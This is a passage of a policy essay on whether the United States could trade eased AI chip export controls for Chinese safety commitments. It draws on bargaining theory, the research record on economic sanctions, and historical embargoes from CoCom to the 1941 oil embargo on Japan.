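Here Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20% of the prize, the rival's chance of winning must rise by more than 25 percentage points before bargaining fails. Powell used the same reasoning to qualify Fearon's result that a sudden jump of any size can cause a war. In Fearon's model, this is true only because the cost of war becomes negligible to very patient states. If war destroys a fixed share of the prize, only a large jump is sure to cause one.

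Powell's correction gives less reason for optimism about chip deals than about avoiding war, because refusing to sell chips wastes much less than fighting does. If the refusal wasted only 5% of what was at stake, a shift in power of just over 5 percentage points would be enough to block the sale. The formula is about wars, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests why a government might reject a chip deal over a change in power that it would never fight to prevent.

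Powell also described a domestic version of the problem, in which a leader may reject a settlement that would benefit the country because accepting it would make losing office more likely. A president could believe that a chip deal was in the national interest and still expect it to help political opponents.

Fearon suggested in his 1995 article that the side growing stronger can sometimes solve the commitment problem by giving up some sources of its strength in advance. Sending chips in instalments, or with a lock that lets the seller disable them, would apply the same idea by limiting how much power the follower gains before it keeps its side of the bargain.

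### Chips stay delivered

The leader cannot recall chips from a Chinese data centre if the follower breaks its promise. If the leader sends all its chips at the start and the follower then abandons its commitment, the follower keeps its gain of 5 and avoids most of its loss of 3, while the leader loses 4 and gets little in return. Asking the follower to go first would shift the risk to the follower, which would take its loss before receiving any chips.

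The leader's disadvantage fades as the chips age. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a chip released 34 months later would be about four times as fast. A follower that wanted to keep up would therefore have some reason to keep its safety commitments until the next shipment, unless it had found another supplier by then.

Some safety commitments are just as hard to undo. Once Chinese officials have explained to the Americans how a military AI system failed, they can't take that information back. China might therefore want to receive some chips before sharing anything sensitive.

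Unenforceable promises may still have value. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could pay another to avoid a conflict. Non-binding payments left the players better off than theory predicted. In theory, such payments should have been useless because the recipient could take the money and fight anyway. Binding payments worked better, though 30% of responders rejected binding offers. Governments have far more at stake than the players did, so they have more reason to be careful about trusting a rival.

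### Commitments that need no payment

If the follower would make a commitment anyway, the leader doesn't need to offer chips in exchange. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, each thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

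MacCarthy and Schonander want the current AI talks to follow this model. They borrow the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a parallel arrangement, the two countries share what they know about a danger, and each acts on it without demanding anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks. In particular, they reject giving China better chips in return for limits on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

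Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants more ambitious safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". But he also wants to keep export controls out of the talks. The constraints on American AI would then have to be most of what the United States offers, and modest ones might not get China to concede much.

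Washington has good reason not to offer chips for something Beijing would do for free, because the offer could delay an agreement that both sides already want. Fearon argued that states have an incentive to misrepresent what they want to get better terms. If Chinese officials learned that Washington would trade chips for a channel to report AI accidents, they could describe the channel as a sacrifice and refuse to open it until they received the chips.

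However, a commitment that is easy to keep may not change what a state does. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states obey most treaties because most are shallow. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They were challenging researchers who had noticed that states usually obey treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little. They compared this reasoning to judging a school orchestra by how few mistakes it makes, without asking whether it has chosen easy music.

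Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Downs and his co-authors gave an example in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can protect an agreement to cut them by 5%. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can't protect a cut of more than about 37%.

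International AI agreements have mostly been shallow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that rivalry between the great powers has reduced ambitious proposals to minimal pledges. One of its examples is the Bletchley Declaration from a 2023 international AI safety summit in Britain, in which the binding commitment was to meet again. But shallow agreements can still be useful. The 2024 statement gave each government some information about the other's intentions and made it more embarrassing for either to change its position.

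### Which commitments China might make anyway

A channel for reporting incidents requires close to no outside concession, since each government gains from hearing about the other's accidents. Reporting its own is less attractive, but it receives the other side's reports in return. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments might promise to contact each other about urgent events between regular meetings. A duty to report failures in secret military systems would be much harder to negotiate on these terms, because either side might fear revealing more than it learned.

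Some limits on military AI are also in each country's own interest. No government has an obvious reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war without its permission. If keeping a human in charge of major operations is equally attractive, the Shenzhen agreement probably required no concession either. But if one side expected weapons that select their own targets to help it win, it would need a concession to agree to ban them.

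Keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists involves two very different requests. The first is to prevent theft of the most capable models, which both countries want to do. The second is for Chinese companies to stop releasing models for download, which is much more demanding. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all of China's models are open source and that the companies use this to spread their technology around the world. Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to make those companies less competitive. The US would also be asking China to give up something the US government encourages at home.

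Chips may be most useful in exchange for a commitment to stop releasing model weights openly. A Chinese company with more computing power could run its models for paying customers instead of giving them away, so the chips might reduce what it loses by making the commitment, as well as compensate it for the loss. But the company could also use the chips to train stronger models, and the commitment problem would return.

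Limits on AI development are the safety commitment that either country is least likely to accept alone, but each might accept them in exchange for nothing more than the other's restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled a pause in which both countries benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to continue in secret. The pause can last only while the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating does not exceed what either country gains from cooperating.

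In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas, and this help fades as the gap closes. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, leaving the leader far less time to respond to cheating. Deterring cheating would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to make the pause impossible from the start.

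No likely chip sale would give China as much compute as the United States has, but a large one would narrow the gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how AI agreements could be made to last, treats an agreement as most stable when breaking it first would least improve a side's chance of winning the race. Selling chips to China in return for a pause would increase what China could gain by breaking the pause, so the United States would do better to offer its own restraint instead.

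## How often economic sanctions win concessions

Even if countries could trade chips for safety commitments, pressure may rarely lead to such a deal. AI export controls are too new to have much of a record, but economic sanctions have a long one, and researchers have tried to measure how often they work.

### What counts as a case, and as a success

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, third edition, 2007) examines 174 cases that started between 1914 and 2000. In each case a government, the sender, withdrew normal trade or finance from another state, or threatened to, for foreign policy reasons. The United States was a sender in 109 cases. Where a case had several targets, goals or phases, the researchers often scored them separately, which produced 204 observations.

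They left out ordinary trade negotiations and most export controls meant only to keep weapons and weapons materials out of a country's hands. They included the Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc and China because Washington and some of its allies also wanted to weaken those countries' economies.

Each observation has two scores. The first, for the policy result, is 1 if the sender failed, 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, 3 if the sender partly achieved its goal, and 4 if it largely or entirely did. The second, for the sanctions' contribution to that result, is 1 if they made things worse, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they helped substantially, and 4 if they were decisive. The researchers multiply the two scores and call a product of 9 or more a success. A success needs at least a 3 on both, since 4 × 2 is 8.

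Hufbauer and colleagues scored, for example, the sanctions that the United States began in 1991 to stop China from contributing to weapons proliferation. They judged the result unclear but possibly positive, which scores 2, and thought the sanctions had contributed little or nothing to it, which also scores 2. The product is 4, which counts as a failure. Scoring the result one point higher would raise the product only to 6.

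A country imposing sanctions can also get everything it asked for and still have the sanctions count as a failure. From 1975 the United States used trade restrictions to press the Soviet Union to let more Jews emigrate, which it eventually did. The researchers gave the result a 4 and the sanctions' contribution a 2. Multiplying these gives the case a score of 8, which counts as a failure.

The researchers acknowledge that these scores are judgements. They relied heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions about each case, but senders often hide or change their goals, and it is hard to say how much sanctions contributed to a government's change of mind.

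### The success rates

By this standard, sanctions succeeded about a third of the time.

| Sender's goal | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Impairing military potential | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
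| All goals | 204 | 70 | 34% |

A modest change is one that threatens neither the target's government nor its military capabilities, such as freeing a political prisoner or paying compensation for seized property. "Other major policy change" includes giving up territory.

Some of the other patterns are discouraging for chip controls. Restrictions on trade alone succeeded in 25% of observations, compared with 40% when the sender restricted exports, imports and finance together. Excluding Iraq, an extreme case, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its gross national product (GNP), and failed ones cost 1.6%. Chip controls probably cost China a much smaller share, although they hurt an industry that Beijing cares about a great deal. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average, and failed ones lasted 8.4. The chip controls have lasted just over four years, but this comparison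 is weaker evidence than it seems, because senders tend to keep sanctions in place when they aren't working.

None of these patterns deserves much weight on its own. *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* (Drury 1998) reanalysed the data from an earlier edition of the book and found problems serious enough to affect the policy advice drawn from it. The book's authors have also become more cautious. Their third edition replaced the nine "commandments" for policymakers in earlier editions with seven "recommendations", partly because the statistical results were so uncertain.

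### Where chip controls and safety commitments would fall

The chip controls would probably count as an attempt to impair military potential. The Commerce Department justifies them by citing AI's military and intelligence uses, and they hold back a whole Chinese industry as well as particular weapons.

The 31% success rate for this goal is misleading, however, because none of the nine successes is a case of economic pressure alone impairing a hostile power. Four came in wartime, when Britain sanctioned Germany in the First World War, the Allies sanctioned Germany and Japan in the Second, and Britain sanctioned Argentina during the Falklands War. In three others, against Libya, Iraq and North Korea, the sanctioning side also used military force, covert action or a show of force. The remaining two were against South Korea and Taiwan, American allies that agreed in the 1970s to give up reprocessing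 nuclear fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs.

A demand for a safety commitment would belong elsewhere in the table. Reporting AI incidents looks like a modest policy change, while a limit on AI development looks like a major one, or even like disarmament. Hufbauer and colleagues may also treat a goal as major if the target takes it more seriously than the sender does. Americans might see asking Chinese companies to stop releasing their models for download as a small request, but if Beijing disagreed, it would count as major, with a success rate closer to 30% than to 51%.

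Weakening a rival and changing its policy need different measures of success. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reserved the term "economic sanctions" for pressure that makes a country poorer to change its political behaviour. He distinguished this from economic warfare, which weakens an enemy's economy to weaken its armed forces. A strategic embargo is a kind of economic warfare that withholds particular critical goods to prevent or delay military improvements. Pape did not consider such embargoes coercive, because they don't depend on what the target does.

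The current chip controls are a strategic embargo, so delaying Chinese AI by six months would count as a success even if China conceded nothing. If Washington offered to lift the controls in return for incident reports, they would become a sanction, and would succeed only if Beijing agreed to report, regardless of the delay.

### Pape's recount

Pape thought the success rate was far too high. He re-examined the 40 successes that the study's second edition had claimed among 115 cases, and he credited sanctions in only five. He counted a case only if the target had conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, had done so after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and had no more convincing reason to concede.

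| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force or a foreign-backed coup decided the outcome | 18 | India's army conquered Hyderabad in four days in 1948 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but carried on |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | The United States objected to Chile's copper price in 1965 |
| The evidence was indeterminate | 3 | South Africa squeezed Lesotho's economy while also sending commandos |
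| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea cancelled a nuclear reprocessing plant |

The other four successes were the Soviet Union's release of British prisoners in 1933, Canada's decision not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, El Salvador's agreement to keep three murderers in prison, and Nepal's agreement not to buy weapons from China. Pape considered three of the five trivial. He removed 30 duplicate or unsuitable cases, which left five successes in 85, or 6%. Counting the three indeterminate cases as successes would raise this to 9%.

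South Korea and Taiwan are the most relevant cases to AI, because each involved a promise to give up a dangerous technology. Hufbauer and colleagues give both the maximum success score of 16. Pape counted South Korea as a success but not Taiwan, because Taiwan had secretly broken its promise. Whether a safety commitment counts as a success can therefore depend on how well others check that the target keeps it.

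Pape's recount is also flawed because he rechecked only the claimed successes, not the claimed failures, so the number of successes could not go up.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied to Pape in *International Security*, which also printed his rejoinder, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagree mainly about how much sanctions must contribute to an outcome to count as a success. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could achieve a political goal without force. Elliott and her co-authors count a sanction as successful if it made a substantial contribution, even when the sender also used force. They defended this approach again in 2007, arguing that sanctions are usually one of several tools and that a score of 9 was never supposed to mean a triumph. The 2007 edition does score as failures three of the cases Pape disputed: Hyderabad, an American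 attempt to improve human rights in Brazil, and a French quarrel with Tunisia over seized property. It still treats almost all the others as successes.

Pape's question, whether sanctions work without military force, is more relevant to chips, though a government planning a war might reasonably ask whether an embargo would help. The United States is not going to use force to obtain reports of Chinese AI accidents, so past successes that owed much to military force give little reason to expect chip controls to succeed.

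The two sides also disagree about whether greater economic damage brings more concessions. After recoding the cases, Pape found no statistically significant relationship between a target's economic losses and the success of sanctions. His best example was Iraq, which had lost 48% of its GNP by 1997 without giving way. But after the American invasion in 2003, it became clear that UN inspectors, backed by sanctions and occasional air strikes, had eliminated Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Hufbauer and colleagues now give that part of the case a score of 9. For years the sanctions had been working better than outsiders could tell. Outsiders could easily make a similar mistake about a commitment on AI, since compliance may be just as hard to see.

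### Compared with what?

A low success rate doesn't necessarily make sanctions a bad policy. David Baldwin argued that governments should compare them with the alternatives, including the losses each would cause. Suppose a concession is worth 100 to the sender. Sanctions have a 15% chance of winning it and cause losses of 5, so their net value is 15 − 5 = 10. A military threat has a 40% chance but expected losses of 60, so its net value is 40 − 60 = −20. Quiet diplomacy causes no losses but has only a 5% chance, so its net value is 5. The sender should choose sanctions, even though they have an 85% chance of failing.

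Baldwin also wanted a broader definition of success. He thought a sender had already partly succeeded if it harmed the target for refusing. Pape objected that no evidence could then show that sanctions had failed. He also thought that goals as different as changing a rival's policy and pleasing voters at home should not be combined, since what helps with one may not help with the other. These are good objections to Baldwin's definition, but they don't affect his point about alternatives.

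Whether the United States should offer to ease chip controls in exchange for a safety commitment depends on which commitment it wants. It already maintains the controls for other reasons, so asking for something in return would add little burden. The main drawback would come if China accepted, because the United States would then have to supply chips and accept a shorter lead. That is a lot to give up for a channel to report incidents, which China might agree to anyway. There may be no way to get a limit on AI development by giving up less, and a small chance of getting one could be worth more.

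### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Another objection is that studies of sanctions cover the wrong cases. A target that expects to give in once sanctions start to hurt does better to give in when the sender first threatens them. The sanctions that governments impose therefore tend to be against the targets least likely to yield.

Suppose a government threatens 100 countries with sanctions and 50 give in immediately. It sanctions the other 50, and 10 of those give in later. Sixty of the 100 countries conceded, but someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20%.

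Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou derived this result from a game-theoretic model in which neither side is sure of the other's preferences. Daniel Drezner argued that many successes of economic coercion are hard to see for the same reason. Irfan Nooruddin argued that statisticians therefore have to model how a dispute comes to involve sanctions as well as how it ends.

The limited data from Hufbauer and colleagues fit this argument. In 11 of their cases, the sender made a threat and never carried it out. Nine of these were successes, and none lasted more than a year. Without these 11 cases, the overall success rate would fall from 34% to about 32%. The researchers say they may have missed threats made in private. Adding these would probably raise the success rate, but not necessarily by much, because some must be bluffs that the target ignored and the sender quietly dropped.

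The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset was an attempt to fill this gap. It covers 1945 to 2005 and includes threats whether or not the sender carried them out. Bapat and colleagues used it to test which explanations of sanctions' success hold up when the details of the statistical model change. Two did, for both threats and imposed sanctions. Sanctions worked better when an international institution was involved and when they were very costly to the target. Most other explanations held up only in some models. Several factors also affected threats and imposed sanctions differently, which suggests that selection matters. Neither of the two main findings favours chip controls, which no international institution backs and which affect only a small part of China's trade.

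The newer Global Sanctions Database runs from 1950 into the 2020s and covers far more cases than the original study. Research using it finds an average success rate of about a third, close to the older figure, which makes it less likely that the original result was due to the researchers' choice of cases. But the database's judgments of success are based largely on official statements and press reports, and governments seldom announce that their own policies have failed. The newer figure also doesn't answer Pape's objection, because it doesn't show what would have happened without other kinds of pressure.

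Chip controls are an unusual case for the selection argument. A sender usually imposes sanctions after the target has ignored a threat, which suggests that the target is stubborn. But the October 2022 controls came with no demand for a safety commitment, so Beijing never refused to make one. Four years of controls without a concession are therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a clear offer.

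A threat of new controls would more closely resemble the 11 threat cases, but their high success rate is unlikely to apply. Sender and target had warmer relations in those cases than in the rest of the data, and Hufbauer and colleagues suspect that many of the targets were already inclined to change their policies.

### Why rivals concede less than friends

Drezner argued in 1999 that relations matter so much because a state deciding whether to give in also considers future disputes. If it expects more conflict with the sender, it worries more about strengthening the sender and gaining a reputation for yielding. Friendly states have little reason to worry about either, so they can concede just to settle one disagreement.

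A state that expects conflict with a rival may be willing to lose money on sanctions as long as the rival loses more, so it needs less reason to impose them. With a friend, it would rather avoid the disruption. Drezner concluded that states are most eager to use sanctions against rivals, from whom they can expect the smallest concessions.

Hufbauer and colleagues rated relations before each dispute as cordial, neutral or antagonistic. The overall results are what Drezner's argument would predict.

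| Sender's goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Impairing military potential | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals | 46% | 33% | 19% |

The 40% success rate in the antagonistic column comes from six successes in 15 observations, and all six also involved military or covert pressure. Across all goals, sanctions between adversaries succeeded in nine of 48 observations, and seven of the nine involved force or the threat of it.

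Sanctions seeking a modest concession from an adversary succeeded in one of eight cases. In that case, Britain demanded in 1933 that the Soviet Union release imprisoned British citizens. The failures include American sanctions over the Soviet treatment of dissidents and over the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983. The Jewish emigration case, which scored 8, also counts as a failure.

Trade may partly explain why sanctions succeed more often against friends than against enemies. Friends usually trade more with each other, so a sender has more to withhold from them. When the researchers allowed for several factors at once, they found only modest evidence that good relations make success more likely.

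If Drezner is right, China is likely to resist some safety commitments much more than others. Agreeing to any commitment under pressure could make China look weak, but a limit on AI development would also affect the balance of power in later disputes, while an incident channel would barely affect it. Washington could make China look less weak by making the same commitment itself, which would let Beijing present the result as an exchange between equals, but Beijing would still fear further demands.

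### Applying the record to the United States and China

The data include 12 observations in which the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union or China, sometimes with allies. None was a success. The four against China scored 2, 2, 2 and 4. The highest scores were two 8s against the Soviet Union, one for sanctions over Jewish emigration and the other for sanctions over the attempted coup of August 1991. In both cases the United States got what it wanted, but mostly for reasons other than the sanctions.

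Twelve failures in a row are compatible with a fairly wide range of success rates. If the true rate were 22%, a run of 12 failures would still happen about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because the 12 observations are not really separate tests. The sanctions over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan appear twice, once for each of their goals, and much of the rest comes from a single conflict, the Cold War.

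Great powers sometimes yield to economic pressure. In the early 1990s China used it to stop France from selling arms to Taiwan, although China's economy was then only a third the size of France's. Hufbauer and colleagues score that case 12. But the two countries had been on good terms, and France had no reason to think that giving up some arms sales would weaken it in a later conflict with China.

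In 80% of the sanctions cases in the data, the sender's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's, whereas the American economy is less than twice the size of China's at market exchange rates. This difference may not matter much, since sanctions succeeded about as often in the few cases where the ratio was under ten to one. Some of those successes depended on a commodity or a source of credit that the target couldn't easily replace. Advanced chips might give Washington the same kind of advantage as long as China can't make enough of its own.

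The base rate also depends on which past cases count as similar. If Washington demanded incident reports from China, it would be seeking a modest policy change. Sanctions with such goals succeeded in 13% of cases where relations between the two countries were antagonistic and 68% where they were neutral. Hufbauer and colleagues rated American relations with China as neutral when they scored the sanctions of 1989 and 1991. Relations are clearly worse now, but the two presidents still meet and the two countries still trade heavily, so someone applying the same three-point scale could hesitate between neutral and antagonistic.

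New evidence would not quickly settle the difference, even between people who agreed on how to interpret it. Weak Chinese demand for H200s, for example, suggests that China may not find an offer of chips very tempting. Suppose demand this weak is half as likely if China would accept a deal as if it would not. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would lower an initial estimate of the chance of a deal from 68% to about 52%, or from 13% to about 7%.

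The record of sanctions is more useful for comparing demands than for estimating the chance that any one will succeed. Narrow demands have usually had better prospects than sweeping ones, and economic pressure alone has almost never forced a major concession from a rival. Offering China chips in return for incident reports could be worthwhile even with a 7% chance of acceptance, provided the terms were good for the United States. Relying on chip controls to make China accept a limit on AI development would be much harder to justify.

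## Earlier cases of denial between adversaries

An average success rate leaves out what happened in individual disputes. Governments have kept oil, trade and computers from their adversaries for different reasons. Some demanded something specific and offered to lift the restrictions once they got it, while others made no demand.

### CoCom and Soviet computing

In the longest embargo of this kind, from 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies kept militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described CoCom as an informal organisation in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). It had no treaty behind it, so the members had to agree among themselves on what to ban and which exceptions to allow. The embargo came without terms for ending it, so there was no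 particular concession the Soviet Union could have made to have it lifted.

Computers caused a lot of argument because European companies wanted to sell them. According to the historian Frank Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, the United States compromised in the 1970s to keep Britain in CoCom. It let Britain export its slower computers to the East but strictly controlled sales of faster ones.

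In the late 1960s, the Soviet bloc decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers introduced in 1964. The machines came in different sizes but could run the same software, so anyone who copied the hardware could also use the programs. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), planners hoped to have 35,000 of the copies, called Ryad, running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. But the first ones appeared only in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

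ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that "for all intents and purposes" CoCom worked. If CoCom's aim was to keep the Soviet Union behind in computing, that aim was met, but CoCom deserves only part of the credit. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that Western controls and the Soviet policies adopted in response together widened the gap far more than anyone had anticipated. The KGB also got around the embargo, taking advantage of looser controls in the 1970s to set up front companies that bought critical technology, according to The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union*.

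By contrast, denial may have helped China's nuclear programme. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had promised to help China build an atomic bomb, but the help stopped when the two governments fell out in the late 1950s. China continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and knew many of the Chinese scientists, thinks the programme would probably have been less successful if China had kept relying on Soviet help (Hecker 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). Nobody can test this judgement, though, and the Chinese had learned a good deal from Soviet advisers before the advisers left.

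### Arms control during the embargo

CoCom did not prevent arms control. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007) that underground tests of any size remained legal and that both superpowers continued them intensively. The two superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit long-range missiles, in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1987 to eliminate a class of shorter-range missiles.

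Each side accepted limits in these treaties because the other did, not in exchange for Western technology. The treaties of the early 1970s are weak evidence that export controls don't hinder agreements, because trade restrictions were loosening at the same time and better relations may explain both the treaties and the looser restrictions. The 1987 treaty is stronger evidence, because controls were stricter when the two leaders signed it. Washington had pressed CoCom to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions after the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and that policy was still in place.

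By then, however, the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A shortage of good computers held back its economy and some of its weapons, but didn't cast doubt on the country's ability to destroy the United States. Chip controls restrict the same capability that a US–China agreement on AI would cover, so Beijing has more reason than Moscow had to see the controls and the talks as one dispute.

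The United States sometimes shared safety technology with its rivals while denying them other things. One example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone without the right code from setting off a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the successful sharing of this technology with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between the two countries' experts.

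In the early 1980s Harold Agnew, another former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site and brought home a request for help with the locks. Hecker recounts that US officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Pakistan didn't get the locks either. RAND reports that US officials objected because they feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. AI safety research raises a similar problem, since methods that make a model easier to control can also make it more useful to an army.

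### The Siberian pipeline

CoCom depended on allies who agreed about the Soviet threat but often disagreed about trade. Their worst quarrel was over a 5,700-kilometre pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and restricted American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. He wanted an end to martial law, the release of prisoners and talks with the Solidarity trade union.

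The demands were clear enough, but Reagan also had another reason to oppose the pipeline. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), he had been urging West Germany and France to abandon it since long before the crackdown, arguing mainly that they would come to depend on Soviet gas. Moscow therefore had reason to doubt that concessions in Poland would end American opposition.

European companies kept working on the pipeline, so Washington widened the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982) explains that from June 1982 it also applied to American companies' foreign affiliates and to foreign companies using American patents and licences. European governments were furious. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out that, to keep a campaign promise, Reagan had already lifted the embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union. It argues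 that Washington's reluctance to bear its own share of the burden made the sanctions less credible and doomed them.

Several European companies defied the ban. According to a September 1982 news report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, a Soviet freighter in Scotland was taking on equipment made by the British company John Brown Engineering while the US government prepared to punish the company.

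Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982. Four days earlier, according to minutes in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation archive, Secretary of State George Shultz had arranged for the allies to review a package deal on their own trade with the Soviet bloc and agree on what they would say in public. France wouldn't even accept that description, and *France remains apart from gasline accord* (The Press, 1982) reported that President Mitterrand had refused to take part in any trade-off. The Polish authorities had just released Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, but martial law continued until the following July. The gas began to flow in 1984.

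So Washington gave up its leverage over Moscow mostly to repair relations with its allies. The foreign direct product rule, which extends US chip controls to foreign goods made with American technology, carries a similar risk. The United States could offer China relief from the chip controls only if the Dutch, Taiwanese and other governments involved were still enforcing them.

### Japan, 1941

The oil embargo on Japan is the most alarming precedent for denial. Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States had responded by gradually restricting exports to it, including aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which controlled the oil in the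 East Indies, did the same.

Roosevelt had apparently meant to let Japan buy some oil. But Japan needed permission to pay with its frozen dollars, and officials including Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused to give it. The historian Jonathan Utley argued in *Going to War with Japan* (1985) that Roosevelt discovered only in September that the freeze had become a total embargo. By then, resuming sales would have looked like weakness.

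American demands grew over the same months. In July, Roosevelt proposed making Indochina neutral. On 20 November, Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil and other concessions. Secretary of State Cordell Hull considered a three-month truce on similar terms, with a limited supply of oil for civilian use, but dropped it after China protested. On 26 November, he instead offered to restore trade if Japan withdrew from all of Indochina and China. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor had already sailed, although Japan could still have called it back.

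Historians disagree about how much the embargo was to blame. The case for blaming it draws on the records of Japan's leaders' meetings, which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). In October, the navy's chief of staff told his colleagues that it was using 400 tons of oil an hour. Japan had enough for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. The political scientist Scott Sagan concluded that Japan's leaders were not irrational. They faced a choice between a war they might well lose and a settlement they found intolerable, and each month of delay made the war harder to win.

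Japan had already decided on 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, to expand southward even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces this policy to army officers who had wanted since the First World War to make Japan self-sufficient. The embargo confirmed their view that dependence on American oil was a reason to conquer an empire.

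The July decision accepted the risk of war without committing Japan to one. The embargo made the choice about war much harder to put off, so it probably hastened a war that Japanese policy had already made likely. The time pressure that Schelling recommended can also backfire, as it did when Japan's leaders used the time they had left to attack.

### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In 1974 Congress tried to use trade to secure a human rights commitment. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal tariffs and government-backed credit to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main aim was to help Soviet Jews emigrate. The president could waive the restrictions if he received assurances that emigration would become freer.

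It was also very public. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had been quietly discussing emigration with Soviet officials, and the number of Jews allowed to leave had risen from a few hundred in 1968 to about 35,000 in 1973. In October 1974 Senator Henry Jackson released an exchange of letters with Kissinger and announced a benchmark of 60,000 a year. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had never agreed to a number and wrote to Kissinger to deny that there had been any such assurance.

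Congress then made the offer less attractive by limiting new government-backed credit to $300 million over four years. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement. Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 that year, recovered to about 51,000 in 1979, and then dropped below 1,000 in some years of the mid-1980s. Emigration rose and fell with Soviet–American relations, while the amendment stayed the same. It rose sharply under Mikhail Gorbachev, for reasons that went far beyond tariffs. Hufbauer and colleagues scored this case at 8, just short of a success.

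Defenders of the amendment argue that it kept attention on the issue and gave Gorbachev another reason to open the borders. This is plausible, but the public benchmark probably didn't help in 1974. Soviet leaders might have quietly let more people leave, but they were not going to let an American senator announce their emigration figures.

The restriction stayed in law for two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia received normal tariffs from the early 1990s, but only under waivers and later official findings that it complied with the law. Congress did not repeal the amendment for Russia until December 2012, and it attached new human rights sanctions to the repeal.

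The same law let the United States put pressure on China, whose normal tariff status had to be renewed every year. In 1993 President Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress in human rights. China conceded little, American companies feared losing business, and in May 1994 Clinton renewed the status and dropped the condition. This gave China good reason to conclude that it could outwait an American demand tied to trade.

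### Libya's disarmament

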